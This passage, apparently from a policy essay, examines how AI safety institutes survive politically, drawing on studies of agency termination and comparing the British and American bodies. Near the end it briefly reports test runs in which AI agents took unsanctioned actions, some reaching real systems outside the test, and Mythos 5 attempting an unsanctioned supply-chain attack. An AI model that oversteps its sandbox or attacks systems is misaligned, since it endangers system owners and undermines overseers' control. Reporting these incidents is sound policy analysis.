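The clearest sign of how little Washington needed the centre's expertise came in 2026, when the centre's tests apparently had little effect on the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The best evidence is Politico's list, relayed by Transformer, of seven officials who took part in the early discussions of Mythos. It includes the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, but nobody from the centre. The centre's director did not hold technical talks with Anthropic until the following Monday. The treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council argued for terms that suited the industry. Transformer does not cite any new test result as a reason for anyone to change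 position. It says the centre also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This evidence is limited because a journalist's list of participants wouldn't show whether the centre's findings reached the discussions through the commerce secretary, whose department houses it. Transformer also gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports AI safety work, and its article argues for a stronger centre. But an outlet that wanted to promote the centre would have little reason to understate its influence, except to show that the centre needs more authority.

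The centre's expertise was scarce, and Transformer reports that many consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the assumption that the people in power needed the centre's results proved wrong. No law obliges officials to consult it before they restrict a model, and they could settle a dispute about trade, security and a company's standing with the president without knowing exactly what the model could do. Transformer also reports that the centre will have a "crucial" role in the planned voluntary standards, which would give officials more reason to rely on it.

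### When agencies answer their critics

A professional agency still has to decide how to respond to attacks. In the most detailed research on this, *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013) collected publicly expressed opinions about Israel's banking regulator from 1998 to mid-2009 and coded whether it replied. The regulator tended to stay silent on subjects where its reputation was strong and on matters outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to reply on core subjects where its reputation was weaker or still developing.

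A second study, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015), used the regulator's statements from 1996 to 2012 to estimate how the content of an allegation changed the likelihood of each type of reply. When critics said that regulation was too lenient, the regulator was more likely to admit a problem but usually blamed someone else. It tended to deny claims that regulation was excessive. This may be because a regulator can blame leniency on weak powers or other agencies, whereas excessive regulation is plainly its own doing.

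Both studies follow a single agency in one country, and agencies may stay silent for reasons other than strategy. Criticism of an agency's strongest work, for example, may be weaker and less in need of an answer. Other scholars object that the media's habits interfere with the messages agencies try to send. Maor replies that the pattern recurs elsewhere. For example, when the US Federal Reserve was more worried that politicians might reverse its policies, it talked more about subjects on which its reputation was not yet established.

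What an agency says seems to affect opinion. *Managing bureaucratic reputation in the face of crises* describes experiments in which American adults read short accounts of an agency in a crisis, and the agency's response influenced their views. However, their reactions to an invented agency are weak evidence of how a budget committee would react to a real one.

These findings are hard to apply to AI safety institutes. An institute accused of leniency can truthfully say that it has no power to regulate, but saying so also draws attention to how little authority it has. The more useful reply to a technical attack is to publish the test records and let other experts check them, but an institute can do that only if its superiors allow it. The banking studies suggest that the US centre would say least about its strongest work, and since the summer of 2026 it has published little about what individual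 models can do. But Maor warns that an agency's silence may reflect political pressure, and White House officials reportedly ordered the centre's silence.

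## What statistical studies say about agency survival

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment shows how Congress came to close one respected agency, but one case can't show how often agencies end or which are most at risk. Political scientists have looked for patterns by collecting the start and end dates of hundreds of public bodies. Their findings differ considerably, partly because they disagree on what counts as an ending.

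### Measuring the risk

Most of these researchers estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year will end during that year. Suppose the rate is a constant 4 percent. Of 100 agencies, four end in the first year. In the second year, 4 percent of the remaining 96 end, which is slightly fewer than four. After ten years about 66 are left, and after 17 years about half.

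The method also uses agencies that still exist when the data end. If an agency is eight years old at that point, it adds eight years of survival to the data, however long it eventually lasts. Researchers can then estimate how much a circumstance, such as a change of president, raises or lowers the rate.

### Do agencies die?

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports the result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, while Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, report that 15 percent of the 1923 agencies died. These figures are consistent if the 421 includes agencies that were only on the 1973 list, which could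 not count as deaths. A loss of 15 percent over 50 years is a hazard rate of only about 0.3 percent a year.

Lewis found far more agency deaths than Kaufman did. Using the government's official manual, he listed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. (That is 59 percent, as *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, correctly reports. Lewis's article prints 62 percent.) He counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared with all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. Agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger agency did not count. His data contain one ending for about every 26 years of agency life, or close to 4 percent a year. At that rate, about 13 of 100 agencies would last 50 years, compared with 85 at Kaufman's rate.

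Sampling probably explains most of the gap. Comparing two lists of agencies made 50 years apart misses every agency created after the first list and ended before the second. Boin and colleagues list 63 New Deal agencies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. A comparison of 1923 with 1973 would miss the 43 of them that had ended before 1973.

Kaufman also studied only agencies within departments. Many of these agencies did the oldest work of the state, and those that existed in 1923 had already survived their early years. He also defined agency death more strictly. According to Boin and colleagues, he recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of people had disappeared. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Long-established departmental bureaus rarely disappear, but new agencies, which include AI safety institutes, often do.

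### Hostile governments and statutory protection

Lewis also estimated that an agency's hazard rate, or risk of termination, was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president at the agency's creation. If the rate would otherwise have been 4 percent a year, this increase would mean that only half of agencies last ten years, instead of two-thirds. The rate was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, since the agency's defenders then either controlled neither or had no need to bargain.

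Agencies' risk of termination rose most when the government went from complete control by one party to complete control by the other. Lewis puts the increase at 236 percent, but he seems to have added effects that his model multiplies. His published estimates imply that the termination rate was nearly five times as high as it would have been without the change.

Agencies created by statute ended at about half the rate of those created by executive action. The obvious explanation is that a president can't close a statutory agency alone. Congress may also tend to pass laws for agencies that already have strong support, in which case some of the protection comes from that support rather than the law.

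These estimates can be applied roughly to the US centre. Donald Trump belongs to a different party from the president who set it up, and Republicans held Congress and the White House throughout 2025 and 2026. In Lewis's simpler model, those two facts together multiply an agency's risk of termination by about 3.3. A risk of 4 percent a year would become about 13 percent, and an agency facing that risk would still have a three in four chance of lasting two years. The centre's survival since January 2025 is therefore weak evidence that any strategy saved it.

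The party measures are crude, though. Republicans held the House when the Biden administration announced the institute in 2023, so this method would classify the Democratic House that meets in January 2027 as unfriendly to it.

### Age and budget deficits

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the same data after removing temporary agencies and correcting some entries, leaving 398 agencies, 227 of which had ended. They argued that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and that because closing one is costly and hard to undo, they wait until they have enough evidence. If so, an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise while politicians are learning, and fall once the worst agencies have gone. An older theory, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, held that the risk falls from the start as agencies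 gain loyal clients.

The results support a risk that rises and then falls as an agency ages, but they don't establish exactly when it peaks. The peak is at about five years in the raw data and between 5 and 12 years in the main models, and the article concludes that 12 is the best estimate. When Carpenter and Lewis estimated each year separately, the fifth year was clearly riskier than several later ones, but the difference between the first and fifth years only just passed a lenient test of significance. The later fall is therefore better supported than the early rise. If the pattern applies to the US centre and the UK institute, both about three years old, their riskiest years may still be ahead.

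More surprisingly, larger budget deficits seemed to protect agencies. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and concessions to its supporters, and another body usually has to take over its legal duties. In the main models, the hazard rate for closure was roughly 50 percent higher when the government's annual balance was about $100 billion better (in 1995 dollars). When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect shrank and was no longer significant at the 5 percent level in any of their three models. High unemployment raised the risk of closure. Recessions usually bring both unemployment and deficits, so their overall effect is unclear.

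### Insulation and the New Deal agencies

Politicians sometimes try to protect a new agency by keeping it outside existing departments or giving it a board instead of a single head. Boin and colleagues tested whether these designs had helped the 63 New Deal agencies survive, 16 of which still existed in 2007. They counted an agency as ended if it was merged or split, but not if it was renamed and its functions changed somewhat.

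More than half of these agencies lasted no longer than 12 years. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 percent of those that ended, though Democrats had also created them. The party that creates an agency may therefore also close it, but in this case Democrats held both branches for the first 12 years or so, and several relief agencies lost their purpose as unemployment fell.

Agencies outside the existing bureaucracy faced a higher risk of termination than others at first, but a lower one after about five and a half years. The same was true of agencies with boards, except that the change came after about six and a half years. On a separate measure of insulation from the president, more insulated agencies faced a lower risk for about 14 years and a higher one afterwards. Neither creation by law nor a sunset clause, which sets a date for an agency to expire, made a significant difference.

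These results are fragile because the fullest model estimates 20 coefficients from 47 agency deaths. They show no survival benefit from creating an agency by statute, but that is weak evidence against Lewis's estimate, which is based on 251 deaths. The turning points are also too uncertain to guide an agency's design.

### Britain's public bodies

A British government with a majority can usually pass the legislation it wants, so a change of governing party might endanger agencies more than it would in the United States. Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. Ministers didn't direct these bodies, such as regulators and advisory committees, from day to day. They counted mergers and replacements as endings because outsiders might have to reassess the body.

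A change of governing party made no difference to a body's risk of being ended. Right-wing governments ended more bodies than left-wing ones, whoever had created them, and higher public debt also raised the risk. Regulators lasted longer than bodies that represented consumers or other groups, perhaps because closing a regulator makes investors doubt the government's commitments. Bodies that supplied expertise also seemed safer, but the evidence for this was weaker. The model predicts only moderately well, identifying which of two bodies will end first about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

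Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which deliver government services from within departments and so resemble the UK institute more closely. Research on these agencies between 1989 and 2012 found that ministers tended to abolish the ones their predecessors had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be abolished, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. This suggests that good work may not protect an agency, although meeting official targets is not the same as having a strong reputation. Agencies that depended less on budget appropriations had some protection.

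The table sets the American and British findings side by side.

| Factor | American agencies | British bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Risk probably rises in the early years, then falls | Public corporations are at high risk in their first five years |
| Statutory basis | About half the risk after 1946; no clear effect for New Deal agencies | No direct estimate; executive public bodies and non-ministerial departments outlast advisory bodies |
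| Insulation from political leaders | Effects reverse as New Deal agencies age | Regulators last longer |
| Change of party or leader | Higher risk under a president of the other party | No party effect for arm's-length bodies; new ministers endanger executive agencies |
| Budget pressure | Larger deficits may lower the risk | Higher debt raises it |

The British findings on parties and ministers are compatible, because ministers often change while the same party stays in power, and ministers have more control over executive agencies than over arm's-length ones. The American and British findings on money are harder to reconcile. The researchers measured different things, since debt builds up over many years and a deficit is one year's shortfall. A British government may also find it easier to merge small bodies as a show of thrift, whether or not that saves money.

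### Three names, and how many endings?

How a study defines termination can determine whether it counts an agency as having survived. The US centre has had three names since 2023, but it has stayed inside NIST and kept testing models. It has ended twice if every new name counts as a termination, but not at all if only the loss of its main function counts.

Lewis's rules give different answers. He treats an agency as new if it has a new name and different functions. The June 2025 change created a new agency by that test, because Howard Lutnick rewrote some of the institute's tasks, but the autumn 2026 change did not. However, Lewis counts an agency that keeps some of its functions as ended only if its location also changes, so the old institute never ended under that rule.

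The same disagreement affects older agencies. Lewis counts the National Archives and Records Service as a new agency in 1949, when the National Archives moved into the General Services Administration with a new name and more responsibilities. Boin and colleagues see the same organisation, with the same leader, staff and building.

When a study covers only a few bodies, the rule for what counts as an ending greatly changes the results. The US centre and the UK institute have existed for about six years combined. A rule based on names gives three endings in that time, or one every two years, while a rule based on function gives none. A researcher who used the name-based rule to study reframing would also conclude that reframing ends agencies, because the rule counts every renaming as an ending.

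### Surviving without the work

Even a sensible definition of termination can group together agencies whose staff and tasks had different fates. Lewis counts both the Bureau of Mines and the National Biological Service as terminated. When Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995, most of its functions ended and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs, according to Boin and colleagues. Most of the National Biological Service's biologists and their work moved to the Geological Survey.

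An agency can also lose part of its purpose and still count as surviving in a statistical study. In 2010 a new British government reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. It kept the agency but moved food labelling and authentication back to departments under ministers' control. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes, Greasley and Hanretty report.

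Carpenter and Lewis recognised that budget cuts can make an agency ineffectual while it still legally exists. They excluded such cases because they judged them rare and often followed by formal closure, but they did not say how many there were. Cuts are also only one way to weaken an agency. The US centre has lost tasks, has reportedly had its model assessments halted, and has gone months without a permanent director. Data on terminations would not show any of this.

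### Applying the results to AI testing bodies

None of these samples fits an AI safety institute well. Lewis included bureaus inside departments but excluded research institutions and offices too small for the government manual. Greasley and Hanretty excluded units that ministers control directly. The US centre's parent department could dissolve it by reassigning a few dozen people. An official manual might not record that change, so the published rates could well understate the centre's risk of closure.

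The studies also have far better data on an agency's design and political surroundings than on what its leaders did, so they can't show whether bargaining, coalition-building or staying silent best helps an agency survive.

Better data on the AI bodies themselves will take a long time to accumulate. The seven that existed by October 2024 have operated as AI safety institutes for at most about 20 years combined. At a termination rate of 4 percent a year, the expected number of closures so far is less than one. Even if all seven are still open, that is almost no evidence that they are more likely to survive than other agencies.

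## How AI evaluation bodies differ from other agencies

AI safety institutes differ from most of the agencies in the survival studies, and they may be unusually vulnerable. They have little or no statutory basis, and they usually need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. Their staff could earn far more at the companies they test, and those companies are also among their main supporters. Intelligence agencies value the institutes' findings and may want to take over their work. Demand for this work also jumps after an incident.

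The UK institute and the US centre share all six features, and both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Since then, the UK institute has gained money and influence, while the US centre has lost much of its freedom to publish. The shared features alone can't explain that difference.

### The British and American bodies compared

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money, 2026 | About £66 million ($89 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
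| New money | £120 million announced in October 2026 | $28 million requested for fiscal 2027, not yet approved |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Perhaps 30 |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Director of NIST, acting |
| Political link | Minister who attends cabinet; technology chief advises the prime minister | Commerce Department; informal reporting to a White House office |
| Published results on American models, 2026 | Yes | Only as comparisons in reports on Chinese models |

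The press gives two roughly compatible ratios for the UK and US budgets. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the institute's budget is about $89 million. That is almost six times the US centre's budget, which Transformer puts at $15 million by including half of the centre's loan. The Associated Press compared the British budget with the US centre's $10 million appropriation alone and got "about one-eighth". The fraction is now closer to one-ninth, so the AP probably used an older exchange rate or a lower British figure.

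The new British money is a much bigger change than any in the US centre's funding. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, over five times what Congress has appropriated for the US centre in three years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the wider security package partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

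The staff figures are less certain. A May 2026 New York Times profile, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives the UK institute roughly 100 employees. Transformer's ratio of more than three to one implies about 30 at the US centre. AISI's own website is not a useful check on the UK figure because it still advertises "over 30 technical staff", about the size of its whole London office in May 2024.

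The two bodies also differ in what they make public. The UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. Its October publications include a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. The US centre has apparently published no assessment of an individual model since July.

Party politics only partly explains the divergence, because both bodies survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute, and Labour governments under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham kept it. But Donald Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy, whereas Labour had no similar objection to the institute.

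The location of the companies probably matters more. Britain has no major AI developer, so a finding that embarrasses OpenAI or Anthropic does not harm a leading British company. The institute also gives British ministers a role in a technology that other countries build. American officials already have that role, and they also have to consider the interests of American exporters.

British ministers have also sponsored the institute much more actively. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The institute's good work may be part of the reason, since ministers like to be associated with success.

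Civil-service rules explain the least. They affect hiring and dismissal, and the American rules on probation did make the centre's new staff easier to dismiss. But a British minister could also order an institute inside a government department to stop publishing. None has, and the best explanation seems to be that ministers support the institute, which is easy for them to do because the companies are foreign. This is a judgement, since there are only two bodies to compare.

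### A weak legal footing

The UK government set up its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026 the institute's minister, Kanishka Narayan, held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the institute has probably moved too. No act of Parliament prevents such a move.

In his 2026 comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, Rost rated the institute's resilience "strained", the third of his four grades. He considers an arrangement resilient if it has back-ups and weakens gradually under stress instead of collapsing. He points out that the institute has no legislative basis, that the government renamed it within 15 months, that politicians changed its scope, and that nothing would replace it if it failed.

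These facts are right, but the missing law explains less of the rating than it seems to. Rost gave the same grade to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices, which has decades of legislation behind it. The agency had lost about 15 percent of its workforce, and its checks on devices already in use were weak. He rated the European Union's regime "adequate" because it spreads the work among many bodies, even though most weren't operating yet.

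Other agencies have also lasted without a statute. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, began in 1909 and had no act of its own until 1989, but survived because successive governments wanted what it did. The Office of Technology Assessment had a statute and closed anyway. The institutes' weaker legal position therefore differs from that of other agencies only in degree. It makes reframing easy to impose, since a minister can change an institute's name and tasks in a day. It also leaves the institute less able to negotiate, because it has no guaranteed consultation or parliamentary vote to bargain with.

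In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* that the institute has no statutory power, and called for a single AI regulator. In November, a Commons committee listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training or prohibit a release.

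That regulator would be separate from the institute, which would supply technical evidence. There is a good case for the split, since developers may be more open with a tester that can't punish them. But the institute would be no harder to abolish unless the same bill also wrote it into law. The regulator might eventually hire its own testers.

The government has not committed to any of this. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that he would look at regulation if it became a better way to secure testing. In October he promised to examine changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. The wider AI bill that many had expected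 since 2024 had still not appeared by September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The institute has no statute and needs the support of the legislators who might give it one, but it hasn't always helped its own case in Parliament. In a letter to de Zoete titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute finally offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

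### Access by consent

The first American access agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's arrangements are also voluntary. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in 2024 that some developers had not let the UK institute test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. Rost rated the institute's power to correct or stop a system as "failing", his lowest grade.

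Events in 2026 showed that a developer's consent may not be enough. The UK institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos before its release, but in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute said in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States.

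Bloomberg then reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Narayan lobbied against the policy, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would again test the latest models before release. It was already evaluating some, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to models more widely.

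The institute's technical reputation did not prevent the interruption, and a minister's diplomacy seems to have ended it. Smaller institutes have less to bargain with. After the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos in June, delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked to be told about such decisions earlier, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

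The closest parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites only in countries that have agreed to inspections. A country can leave the underlying treaty with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, and the agency's most intrusive inspections are voluntary. AI testers are therefore not unique in depending on consent, but Rost identifies what looks like a difference in kind. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as capable as the thing they inspect, whereas an AI test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one.

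A developer's consent also matters less once a model's weights are public. The US centre can test such a model without permission, which may partly explain why the only assessments it has published since 2025 are of Chinese open-weight models.

Because an institute depends on consent to test models, it must continually negotiate with companies and sometimes with a foreign government. This dependence also makes professionalisation a weaker defence, because a company can withhold its next model from an institute that published an unwelcome report.

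### What compulsory testing changes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, does not have this problem. It buys cars on the open market, crashes some of them and publishes star ratings. Because it buys the cars itself, a manufacturer that dislikes a rating can't keep its next car out of the test. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, so the agency doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, but it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

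Publishing results also builds support for the regulator. Car buyers use the ratings, and manufacturers advertise good ones. An AI developer whose model did well in a published test would have a similar interest in the tests continuing.

Politicians can still interfere with agencies that have legal powers. In 1981, under Ronald Reagan, the US car safety regulator withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had not given adequate reasons for the change, as the law required. When Howard Lutnick rewrote the US centre's tasks in 2025, there was no binding rule to withdraw, and probably nobody had grounds to sue. A statute can therefore make coalition-building much more effective, because allies can go to court as well as write letters.

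The approach used for cars would only partly suit AI. A manufacturer can recall a car, but the Commons committee heard that some AI models can't reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. Testing those models after release is too late, so a body that runs compulsory AI tests would need access beforehand, which is closer to how governments treat new medicines.

### Staff with better offers

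Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The UK institute has still attracted people with other options, such as Xander Davies, who leads its team of simulated attackers and joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute also planned in 2024 to open an office in that city to recruit specialists who already lived there.

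Financial regulators have had the same difficulty for decades, since a good bank examiner can usually earn more at a bank. In 1989 Congress let the main federal bank regulators set pay outside the ordinary government scale, and it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom in 2002. Those agencies still pay less than Wall Street, but they can recruit. The problem is worse for AI bodies because the pay gap is unusually wide and the pool of experts unusually small. H.R. 9363 would apply the same remedy on a small scale, with 15 specially paid posts.

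The pay gap makes professionalisation fragile and makes it easy for individual staff to leave, as Levine's free exiter problem would suggest. In place of salary, a government testing body can offer, among other things, public service and the chance to publish. If so, the halt on the US centre's model assessments took away a benefit that the centre couldn't afford to replace with higher pay.

Moves between government and AI companies can also damage trust in a body's independence. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public research-funding agency. He does not work for the institute, but critics could raise the same objection when its senior staff change jobs.

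### Allies who are also under test

The UK institute's supporters include the industry it examines. The technology trade association techUK welcomed the extra £120 million in *Budget Bytes*, having asked for it in its Budget submission. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in credits and model access for a separate government programme on biological risks.

Drug regulation is a close precedent. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products, and they regularly support renewing those fees because they want quick decisions. Critics worry about the regulator's independence too. But the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, so companies that help to fund it risk having their own drugs rejected. AI developers risk much less by supporting a body that can't block a release. Their support makes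 a coalition easier to assemble, but they may withdraw it if the coalition asks for compulsory powers.

Companies would still influence government if the institutes were left weak. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards on two Anthropic models in June. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and within about a day the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Rasser argues that acting on a company's unverified claims is already a form of capture, and that a statutory review agency would be better protected against it. He is probably right that an official test would have been a better basis for the decision, but the US centre had apparently already run one, to little effect.

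### Findings that interest intelligence agencies

A test that shows how a model breaks into computers is useful both to spies and to the people who defend those computers. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering having the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other security offices oversee the review of new models, according to Hatheway. The June executive order then gave the classified part of the work to security agencies.

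An intelligence agency has been involved in NIST's work before, on computer security. In 1984 a directive from President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including many civilian ones. Congress objected, and a 1987 law made the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, responsible for the security standards of unclassified federal systems. The NSA stayed influential because the Bureau needed its expertise. After documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of NIST's encryption standards, NIST withdrew the affected method. Legislation can therefore keep a standards agency's work in civilian hands without making it fully independent.

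In Britain, the institute and the security agencies have mostly worked together. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute will work with the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The Budget also provided £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents, and this unit could become the institute's partner or its rival.

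An AI evaluation body that describes its work as national security gains a justification that most politicians accept, but it also invites them to ask why a security agency isn't doing the work.

### Demand after an incident

Disasters have long strengthened regulators. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The AI incidents of mid-2026 drew political attention too, but had not yet changed the law. In Britain, MPs asked questions about them, and the government announced the extra £120 million about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In Washington, Jay Obernolte's bill had not become law by late November.

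The AI bodies are unusual in that their own tests can cause incidents. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, although the institute found no resulting harm. In October the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain.

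Laboratories that handle dangerous germs sometimes expose their own workers, which gives AI testers a precedent for handling their own accidents. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It published an account of the mistakes and temporarily closed the laboratory involved. An AI tester that has an accident can protect its reputation in much the same way, but only if its superiors let it publish what went wrong.

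Incidents help coalition-building most, because legislators who had no interest in a testing body now want one. Their interest may not last, and it doesn't always benefit the body already doing the testing. In Washington, the companies' voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed the summer's incidents, but Congress had approved no new money for the US centre by late November.
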